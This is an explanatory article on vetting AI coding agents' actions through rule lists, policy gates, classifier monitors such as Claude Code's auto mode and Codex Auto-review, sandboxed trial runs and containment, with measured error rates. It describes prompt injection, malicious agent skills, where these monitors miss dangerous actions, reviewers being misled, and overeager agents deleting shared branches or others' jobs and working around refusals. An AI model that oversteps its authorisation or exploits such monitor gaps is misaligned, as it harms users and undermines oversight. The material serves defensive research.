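# Static inspection and sandboxed execution as ways to vet the actions of AI agents

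## What is vetted, and the three ways to vet it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can act for it in ways such as reading and changing files, running commands, searching the web and sending messages. The model itself produces only text. An *action* is anything it proposes that would have an effect outside the model, and a person or a program must decide whether each action may go ahead. With early coding agents, the user usually decided by clicking to approve or refuse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 account of the company's coding agent Claude Code, reports that people who face many approval prompts stop paying close attention to them.

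Automatic vetting takes three main forms. The first is to read the action and judge it before it runs. The second is to run the action in an isolated environment first and watch what happens. The third is for the people who deploy the agent to restrict what any action can reach, so that a bad one does limited damage even if nobody spots it.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the core of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most agents work in much the same way. A program around the model, often called the harness, puts the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments (for example, "shell" with the argument "ls", which lists the files in a folder). The harness runs the call,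 adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call.

Anthropic's developer documentation describes one short session of the loop. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then requests the contents of two files, then an edit to one of them, then a second test run. The tests pass, and the model writes a closing message. The user's one-sentence request led to five tool calls. Larger jobs chain dozens of calls, and Bolin mentions hundreds.

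The obvious time to check an action is after the model requests it and before the harness executes it, because nothing has happened yet. Anthropic's software has "hooks" at this point, which let a developer's own code intercept, alter or block a call. A refusal need not end the session. The harness gives the model a rejection message instead of a result, and the model typically tries another approach. A check after the tool returns is too late to prevent the action, but it can still screen the output before the model reads it. Operating systems and network filters can also refuse a single step of an action while it is being executed. When the agent is going to use a package that somebody else wrote, the user or the marketplace can examine the package before it is installed.

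### How much an action can hide

The text of a single call with fixed arguments shows the most about what the call will do. If the call deletes one named file, the text gives both the operation and the target. The tool's name alone is usually not enough to judge whether a call is safe. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) separates calls to harmful tools from calls to harmless tools with risky arguments. For example, whether an email tool is safe to use depends on the attachment and the address. Sometimes the text doesn't give the argument's value. Anthropic's current documentation describes a command that deletes a folder and everything in it, where the folder's name is in a variable that nothing in the visible conversation has set. Because the text does not show what would be deleted, Claude Code's classifier (a model that labels a proposed action as allowed or blocked) blocks the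 command until the user names the exact path or the agent writes it out in full.

A single line typed into a shell, the program that takes text commands for the operating system, can also chain several commands together. A command that gathers files and a later one that sends files away may each look harmless on their own. Anthropic's classifier therefore treats the whole chain as one action. When the agent writes a file and then runs it, the classifier also treats those steps as one action and judges what the file contains.

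A script adds a further difficulty because it can branch on what it finds. For example, a cleanup script that deletes everything older than ninety days does nothing in a new project but may remove years of work in an old one. Reading every line of the script doesn't reveal which will happen, because that depends on the age of the project's files.

Agent skills can hide the most. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced them as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent loads when a task calls for them. Installing one means copying a folder. Pandey, Singh and colleagues explain in *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) that the instructions then direct the agent, and the scripts run with whatever files, network access and passwords the session already has. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) identifies two features that make skills hard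 to vet. A bundled script may download and run more code from the internet, in which case the inspected folder does not contain the code that matters. And a single approval at installation covers all later actions, with no further confirmation.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, give a real example of a skill presented as a calculator that contains a script giving an outsider control of the user's machine. They collected 98,380 skills from two public registries, flagged 4,287 as suspicious by searching their text, ran those in isolation, and confirmed 157 as malicious after manual review. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) points out that skills written in good faith can also be dangerous, because weak instructions or code can let untrusted content steer the agent.

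Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills by reading them and by running nearly all of them in a sandbox. They found evidence in the text that half could run shell commands, but saw only about one in twelve do so in the sandbox. The figures are consistent because each session exercised only a few of the paths through a skill's code. The two methods differ in *coverage*, the share of an action's possible behaviour that a check takes into account. The comparison is rough because a language model inferred the capabilities from the text, and most skills ran only once, with no control run to separate the skill's activity from the agent's.

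### The methods defined

*Static inspection* means judging an action from its text, arguments and context without running it. Mou and colleagues write the task as a function:

*y* = *f*(*a*, *H*, *u*, *T*)

Here *a* is the proposed action, *H* the record of earlier actions and their results, *u* the user's original request and *T* the description of the available tools. The output *y* is a label, which in their test set is "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Inspection covers more than the command itself because the same deletion may be right after one request and wrong after another. Designers differ over how much of *H* to include. Anthropic's classifier, for example, leaves out tool results. Such checks are in everyday use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would send actions to such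 a classifier by default.

A *trial run* executes the action in a sandbox and records its effects, and the decision comes afterwards. Liu and colleagues put each suspicious skill in a container, an isolated environment that shares the host machine's operating-system core, and ran it for up to sixty seconds. They logged network traffic, changes to files and the requests that programs made to the operating system. They also planted fake passwords and keys, so a fake key sent to an outside address was direct evidence of theft. The usefulness of such a record depends on *fidelity*, which is how closely the sandbox matches the environment where the action would really run.

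*Containment* limits what an action can reach, whatever the action does. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* contrasts containment, in which the builder controls what the agent can do, with supervision, in which a supervisor watches what it does. Builders usually use sandboxes, virtual machines (simulated computers with their own operating systems) and egress controls, which determine the outside addresses a program may contact. The aim is to cap the "blast radius", the damage a failure could cause. If a password never enters the sandbox, nothing inside the sandbox can leak it, whether the failure came from the user, the model or an attacker.

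A *runtime monitor*, like a trial run, involves watching an action execute, but it watches the real execution and stops a forbidden step before it takes effect. Claude Code, for example, can check each network connection that a sandboxed command attempts against a list of approved hosts. A monitor that stops a command at its fourth step does not undo the first three. Monitors often enforce containment.

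The word "sandbox" has two senses, containment and observation. *Sandbox*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a restricted environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from every resource it has no authorisation to use. The second sense matches what NIST's catalogue of security controls calls a "detonation chamber", in the entry reproduced as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-44*. This is an isolated environment in which an organisation opens suspicious attachments and runs suspicious programs to find out whether they are malicious. One container can serve either purpose. If it is used only for containment, the work done inside is real, and a deleted file is gone. If it is used for observation, the run is a trial, and the staff can discard the container once they have reached a verdict.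 Saying that an agent "runs in a sandbox" therefore leaves open whether anyone is observing it.

Detonation chambers come from malware analysis, where analysts had to choose between reading code and running it long before there were AI agents. An analyst could read a suspicious file and compare its contents with known malicious code. This is quick and carries little risk, but *NIST 800-53 SI-3*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes how attackers can encode malicious code, compress it or hide it inside another file, so that the contents on disk reveal little. Analysts could instead run the file on an isolated machine and record what it did, because a disguised program still has to act to do harm. By 2020 the practice had an international standard, *Requirements and guidelines for dynamic malware analysis in a sandbox environment* (2020), from the ITU, the United Nations agency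 for telecommunications. Researchers had also applied the method to other kinds of add-on. Pandey and colleagues cite a project that ran 48,332 browser extensions and another, in 2020, that ran 30,801 voice-assistant skills. Researchers also studied whether programs behave the same inside the chamber as outside it. Agent skills closely resemble these earlier cases because they are also packages from strangers. A command that an agent has just composed is less similar, because whether it is dangerous may depend on what a particular user wanted.

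### Counting the errors

Any check that gives a verdict can make two kinds of error. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous.

| | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocks | 40 | 199 |
| Check lets through | 10 | 9,751 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 |

The *false negative rate* is the share of dangerous actions that the check lets through, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, here 199 out of 9,950, or 2%. Harmless actions are so much more common that, even at a 2% false positive rate, about five out of every six blocks in the table hit a harmless action. A stricter setting would catch some of the ten dangerous actions that got through, but it would also block more harmless ones. Neither rate means much alone, since a check that blocked everything would have a false negative rate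 of zero.

Both rates apply to static inspection and to trial runs. They do not directly describe containment, which gives no verdict on individual actions. The relevant questions for containment are how much harm it still allows and how much useful work it prevents.

### Why an agent would do something dangerous

Anthropic's March 2026 account gives four reasons an agent may do something its user would not want. The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal and is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it happened to find. It may misjudge what an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy. Instructions hidden in a file, web page or tool output may redirect it from the user's task, which is called *prompt injection*. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic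 wrote at the time that it did not see this in practice but evaluated for it before every release. These four reasons cover only cases where the user means well, and Anthropic's article on containment adds users who direct the agent to do harm, out of malice or carelessness.

Blocking the action works equally well in all of these cases, but how well it can be recognised varies. An overeager agent has no motive to disguise a command, but there is also no hostile plan to detect, and the action looks like ordinary problem-solving taken a step too far. An attacker who writes an injection or a malicious skill has good reason to make the harmful part look routine, and a misaligned model might too.

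The problem can arise in ordinary work. In one case from the account, adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work within a project's code repository. Some branches exist only on the programmer's machine, while others sit on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the ones to remove, and issued a delete command. Anthropic classes this as an action to block because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

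Static inspection would mean judging from the delete command and the user's four words whether the words covered the command. A trial run on a copy of the repository would show exactly which branches the command deleted, but not which ones the user wanted to keep. Containment would depend only on the agent's access rights. If those did not include deleting branches on the server, the command would fail regardless of what the user had meant.

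## The case for judging an action before it runs

People who favour static inspection point out that a refused action has no effects, so nobody has to restore a deleted file or replace a leaked password. They add that most of what an agent does is easy to judge. A coding agent spends much of its time reading files and searching a project, and software can allow such calls at once and closely examine only the few that could do damage.

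Inspection can also consider whether an action is permitted, which a record of its effects does not show. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. As with the old branches, a trial run would not have shown that the user never named that job or that it might have belonged to somebody else.

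All of this assumes that somebody, or some program, judges the action well. At first that was the user's task.

### How well people do it

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they don't approve everything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

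Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. The sample was not representative. The developers were also describing their own habits, which if anything would make them look more careful than they are.

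*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt had shown a command without its effects. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

Many users turn the permission prompts off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Nearly all of these rules allowed either every command or any code in a given programming language, which is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An automatic check would therefore add a check for many users who now have none.

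### Rules and gates

The simplest automatic check is a list of rules. Claude Code has rules that deny a command, rules that make the agent ask first, and rules that allow the command. The harness checks them in that order and applies the first match, so a narrow permission cannot override a broad ban. The harness, not the model, enforces the rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in a prompt can change what the agent attempts but not what the rules allow.

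These rules take almost no compute to run, but they match text, so a rule written for the usual way of starting a program misses the other ways. The documentation says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends a sandbox where a restriction has to hold.

A *deterministic gate* is a more capable kind of rule. It is a small piece of ordinary code that looks at a call's arguments and also at the current state of the system the call would change. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define it as

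*g*(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

One study tested gates, which check an agent's tool calls before they run, on an airline customer-service benchmark where the agent changes bookings for simulated customers under a written policy. The booking tools don't fully enforce that policy. For example, a cancellation tool may check only that a reservation exists before cancelling it, even if the policy forbids cancelling that fare. When the agent was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any error message. The gate reads the reservation before the call runs, and if the policy rules out a cancellation, it blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent.

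Four gates that check actions before they run together raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 attempts, although such checks might be expected to lower it. A larger repetition with fresh random seeds gave nearly the same gain (30.8% to 43.1%). A forbidden cancellation would have failed the task, so blocking it gave the agent another chance. Most of the improvement came on the 26 of 50 tasks where a gate blocked an action. In one task, the customer lied to get a cancellation. Agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16, because the gate checked the booking record and did not rely on the customer's story.

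Not every gate worked well, though. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were mistakes. In a retail version, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes, gates brought no benefit. The positive result also comes from one benchmark, and the researchers wrote the gates from the same policy that governed the test tasks. A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that run.

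Someone has to turn a company's policy, which may run to many pages, into gates. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to extract rules from the policy document, then ran mechanical checks on each rule before putting it to use. The model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated. This included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past the rule. The mechanical checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for a retailer. A further test replayed the surviving rules over old transcripts to find any that refused legitimate work. During development, it caught one that would have refused 95.9% of a tool's calls in successful sessions.

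Once running, the gates check each action in microseconds without calling a model. On the airline tasks, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, or from 234 violations to 3. On the retail tasks, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The gates also blocked some legitimate work. In a banking test without any attack, the agent completed 79.2% of its tasks without the gate and 70.8% with it. One rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or had paid before. It stopped the agent from paying an attacker's account, but it also stopped the agent from paying a genuine bill. The account number appeared only in the bill, and a gate that judges a number by its source cannot distinguish a genuine bill from an attack in that case.

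Gates work when records and arguments settle the matter, but not for questions such as "did the customer agree to this?", which depend on reading a conversation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses code to check dates, amounts and counts, and a separate model to estimate the probability that, for example, the user requested the action. A "no" counts only if the model puts the probability of "yes" at 5% or less. All eight agents tested on telephone-support tasks improved. On the airline tasks, four of six agents succeeded more consistently and two less consistently. The telephone result is limited evidence about authorisation, because that setup also included a check against giving up on a customer too early, which was the main way agents failed there.

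### Classifiers

Shell commands are too varied for anyone to write a check for each, but a classifier can judge commands that weren't in its training data. Mou and colleagues trained one that first judges whether the user's request is harmful, then whether the proposed action is connected to an injected instruction, and finally whether the action is safe. Training gave equal reward for a correct answer to each question.

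On one of Mou and colleagues' test sets, which covers prompt injection, the general-purpose model GPT-4o caught every unsafe call but judged only 56% of all calls correctly, which means it blocked about six in ten harmless calls. Their trained classifier caught 89% of the unsafe calls and, by the same arithmetic, blocked about 7% of the harmless ones. When they returned the classifier's explanation to the agent instead of ending the task, harmful calls fell by 65% on average, and agents under attack completed about 10% more of their legitimate work.

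Anthropic's auto mode is the best-documented classifier in everyday use. The March account describes three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once, as do commands that the user's own rules allow. Auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.
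2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check. The reasoning is that the project's version history lets the user review and reverse them.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, block or allow, and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the answer is "block", the same model rereads the material and reasons through it before deciding. The second reading takes less computation than a fresh one because the system has already processed nearly all of the input.

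The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code and going around other people's review. There are a few exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already lists. The classifier then checks what the user authorised, a step that Anthropic deliberately made strict. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction to go ahead. The user can also tighten the limits in conversation. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, "don't push" makes the classifier block uploads that the default rules would allow.

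The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's own prose, because an agent could argue persuasively for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It also does not see tool results, because they may contain injected instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

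In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when the prose and results were included. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. One drawback of the chosen design is that if the agent deletes job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found it in a search result or made it up.

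Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions in March 2026:

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most informative because those actions came from real sessions. But it is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

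In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new action. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This is awkward for the argument from permission, because inspection is uniquely placed to judge authorisation, yet that is where this classifier most often went wrong.

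*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately tested that weakness with 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. The agent made 253 changes to the system's state, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded what the user had authorised. Part of the reason was that more than a third of the changes were edits to project files, which fall under the second tier and never reached the classifier. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. But even among the 160 actions that the classifier did judge, it let through 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say these results don't contradict Anthropic's figures, because the workloads differ. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer cases this unclear. The result still shows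 how much the error rate depends on how clear the user's instructions are.

### Ten dangerous calls in ten thousand

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, 10 of them dangerous, and auto mode performs at its March rates, including 17% for the dangerous calls.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous calls blocked, of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
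| Dangerous calls let through | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The second stage prevents about 800 mistaken blocks but lets through, on average, one more dangerous call. About 40 of the 48 remaining blocks still stop harmless calls. If only one call in 10,000 were dangerous, there would still be about 40 mistaken blocks and, on average, less than one correct block.

The rate of mistaken blocks would be intolerable if every block stopped the work, but the agent can try another approach, so a mistaken block usually means one retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to asking the user. Missed dangerous calls are a more serious problem. If the misses were independent, the chance of catching all ten out of ten dangerous calls would be only about 16%, and a single deleted database may matter more than the other nine calls together. Anthropic still advises people to review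 high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### People and classifiers compared

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it.

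The testers refused 143 of the planted commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that auto mode had allowed, and the remaining 110 got past both. Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The setting probably widened the gap, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, and somebody guarding a real company database might read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode is known to be weak on commands that would be fine if the user had agreed to them. The study measured only how often each side caught bad commands, not how often it refused good ones.

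Evidence from real use points to the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those where users approved actions manually contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is limited because a model graded the harm and because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

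Outside testers have since measured auto mode under deliberate attack. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. The second result is little evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, because Anthropic's latest models had already resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks with no extra safeguards.

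### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI built a similar check for Codex, but it runs only when the agent asks to go beyond the limits of its sandbox, where it may edit certain folders but has no network access. A second agent then reviews the action (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720. The reviewer refused 7. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

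The two reviewers also work from different evidence. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, lists the agent's visible messages and tool outputs among the material the reviewer typically receives. Only the agent's hidden reasoning is withheld. The reviewer may also look things up before deciding, although it rarely does. This extra evidence gives it a better chance of learning where a file name or job number came from, but also exposes it to the persuasion and injected text that Anthropic's design keeps out. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same actions.

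In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection attacks. Its false negative rate on overeager actions was therefore 9.7%. Auto mode's was 17%, but the two rates are not directly comparable because Anthropic took its 52 cases from real sessions. OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. Because users approve requests so readily, this figure measures convenience more than accuracy.

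In the Trajectory Labs tests, the check itself lowered the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review on. Anthropic commissioned the tests, and OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review soon after them.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They also acknowledge that a model strategically hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions.

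The agent also has to respect a refusal. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, watched the agent proceed another way, and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. Codex instructs its agent not to use workarounds to reach the same outcome, and stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews.

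### Harmless calls that do harm together

One objection to checks that judge one call at a time is that the harm may lie in the combination of calls. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give an example from Brown University, observed with Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku. A developer asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The file contains a private key, which the agent publishes along with everything else. Copying a file and publishing a project are both ordinary actions, and the developer asked for both.

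No fixed rule handles this well. When the Brown researchers replayed the session, a standard sandbox with a single policy let the key leak. A ban on network access would have prevented the leak, but it would also have blocked every legitimate upload. A policy that changed with the session worked. Once the project contained a key, their prototype could cut off the network for the next call or hide that one file from it. If the copied file held only harmless settings, publication went ahead. However, the experiment covered three scenarios, and the researchers assumed that something else would supply the right policy at each step. Choosing that policy is a large part of the difficulty.

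Defenders of inspection reply that a check can consider earlier calls as well as the current one. Mou and colleagues' formula includes the history as an input, and auto mode's classifier receives the earlier tool calls along with the new one, so it can connect the copying with the publishing. Anthropic applies the same reasoning when one agent delegates to another. The second agent receives its task as if a user had written it, so everything it does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent hands the task over, while the user's actual request is still available, and again over the second agent's whole record when it reports back.

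How well this works depends on what the history contains. Anthropic's current documentation describes a rule relevant to the Brown case. The rule blocks an upload that includes a file whose name, location or type marks it as sensitive, unless the user has named both the file and the destination. But the classifier sees no tool results, so if the agent only copied the file, the classifier has to judge it by little more than its name, which is the same whether the file holds a key or a few harmless settings. Codex's reviewer could tell the difference if the agent had displayed the contents earlier, but it would also read whatever else the agent had read.

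The classifier can also stop enforcing a limit that the user stated early in a long session. It looks for such limits in the transcript each time it checks an action, but when a conversation outgrows the model's context window, Claude Code replaces the older parts with a summary that may omit them. According to the documentation, users should write a deny rule for any limit that has to last.

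## The case for running it in a sandbox first

Programmers often clear out old build files and recompile a project with the command "make clean && make". A file in the project, called the Makefile, determines what "clean" deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which an agent proposes this command. In one, it deletes files that the next build will recreate, while in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history. A check that reads only the command receives the same input both times, so either verdict is wrong for one of the projects.

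A file edit shows exactly what will change, but a shell command often runs code that somebody else wrote. If the command is `make`, an inspector can read the Makefile, but it may start a script that starts another script, or a compiled program that few people could read. With a trial run, the inspector doesn't have to predict what the code will do. However the code is written, it has to take an action such as deleting a file or opening a connection to do harm, and a record of the run can show that action.

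Observed effects are also harder to explain away. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends letting the result of a run decide whether an agent's work proceeds, because that evidence does not come from the process that proposed the work, whereas text often does. In their study of two skill marketplaces, Liu and colleagues found one publisher with 85 malicious skills. All 85 carried the same assurance that the user's passwords would never leave the machine, but their setup step downloaded and ran an outside program.

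A sandbox run can also expose harmful behavior without anyone having to establish intent. If a planted fake password turns up in a message to an outside address, a real password would have leaked too, whether the skill's author was malicious or careless, or an injected instruction had redirected the agent. This works best for effects that no legitimate task requires, and less well for deletions and uploads, which users request every day.

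### A trial run, step by step

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, puts every shell command through a trial run. In one recorded case, an agent proposed running a script called "check-deps.py", which by its name should check the software packages that a project depends on. The run had five steps:

1. Copy the state. The agent's project sits in a container, and Caper takes a snapshot of the container before each command.
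2. Run the command. Caper executes it inside the container with the network switched off and with limits on time, memory and the number of processes. It holds back the output, so the agent does not yet see any result.
3. Record what happens. A tracing program logs system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to an address. The log for this script ran to 165 kilobytes.
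4. Compare before and after. Caper discards the routine calls that every command makes, works out which files changed, and writes a short report that links each effect to the process behind it. The script had changed no files. It had read a file that normally holds passwords and keys, printed some text and tried to reach three outside endpoints. The report took up 3.4 kilobytes.
5. Decide. A language model reads the report together with the user's task, the command and the session so far. It blocked the script because reading secrets and contacting outside addresses went beyond a dependency check.

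After a block, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. After an approval, it keeps the changed container and releases the output. An approved command therefore runs only once, because the trial is also the real run. A design that tries the command on a throwaway copy and then runs it again for real depends on the second run going like the first.

Caper can undo only what stays inside the container, which is why the network is off. It records and blocks attempted connections, so a command that needs the internet may fail before reaching its later steps.

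Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, leave the decision to fixed rules instead of a model. Their system, also called Tether, comes from Google DeepMind, Google and two universities. It runs each command in a temporary layer over the real files. The command can read everything as usual, but its changes go into the layer, and a proxy holds its network requests until the verdict. Tether then translates the system calls into a short list of abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and keeps a sensitivity label for every file. After a copy, the new file's label is

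label(copy) = max(label(original), label(destination folder))

where "sensitive" ranks above "public". An upload may go ahead only if the file's label is "public".

Suppose an agent uploads a status report, copies a confidential list of servers into it, then uploads it again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the list changed the report's label. The Brown University case of the published key follows the same pattern. Tether needs no new policy at each step, although somebody still has to label the sensitive files at the start.

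System calls do not show exactly which data went where, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the contents as having moved between them, even if they didn't. As a result, it mistakenly blocked 2.3% of harmless sessions on one benchmark and 5.0% on another. In return, it blocked every attack within its scope. That scope excludes attacks that work through databases or background services, which Tether cannot trace in detail, and attacks that break no rule about files, privileges or data flow.

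Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. On 682 development tasks in which carrying out a reasonable request carelessly would cause harm, 6.7% of Caper's runs ended in harm, against 14.8% to 21.2% for the others. They also built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Caper let harm through in 7.8% of these, and the other systems in 35.3% to 94.1%. Each of these tasks had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the twins. Checks that relied on text tended to block both tasks in a pair or neither.

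The second test exaggerates the advantage because its designers put the harm where checking the request and the command can't reveal it. Inspecting the tool's code as well would have caught some of these cases, though probably few of those in which the tool was a compiled program. The first test is fairer, and Caper's harm rate on it was still less than half that of its nearest rival. Each system attempted each task once.

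### How realistic the sandbox is

A trial run is only as good as its fidelity, and sandboxes range from pure simulation to a complete computer.

The cheapest kind of sandbox simulates tools instead of running them. In ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model receives a tool's description and the agent's call, and writes what the tool might plausibly have returned. Researchers could therefore test agents on bank transfers or door locks without building the tools. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which used ToolEmu to study whether agents would quit a risky task, describes 144 test cases covering 36 sets of tools. An adversarial version of the emulator sets up situations in which a careless agent is likely to fail.

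The drawback is that the result is a guess. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives ToolEmu a false positive rate of 31.2%, but uses the term in a different sense. Human reviewers accepted 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found as realistic, and the paper counts the other 31.2% as false positives.

Later work kept the idea but used it for other purposes. *SafeAgent* (2025) has one simulator for ordinary conditions and another for hostile ones. If the agent opens a manuscript, the hostile simulator generates confidential contents for it. This is a reasonable way to test how an agent handles secrets, but it doesn't reveal what is in the real manuscript. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests the simulators themselves by giving a model an environment's state and an action, then asking for the next state and the output. Caper provides the most relevant comparison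 for vetting. Giving the approving model predicted effects reduced harm but not mistaken blocks, while giving it observed effects reduced both.

A more realistic sandbox is a replica, in which real tools run on stand-in data. *AgentCanary* (2026) gives the agent a working Linux container with a file system and a shell, and adds local imitations of websites, mail servers and business services. Commands in the container delete files and fail partway through, as they would on a real machine. But a replica contains only what its builder put in, so the ninety-day cleanup script would look harmless in one full of new files.

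A full virtual machine lets the tester observe more, because it has its own operating system. A program can install a service or change which programs run at startup, and the tester can see whether it did. *LITMUS* (2026) similarly tests agents on a real operating system. It checks the machine for effects instead of relying only on the agent's account of them, then rolls the system back.

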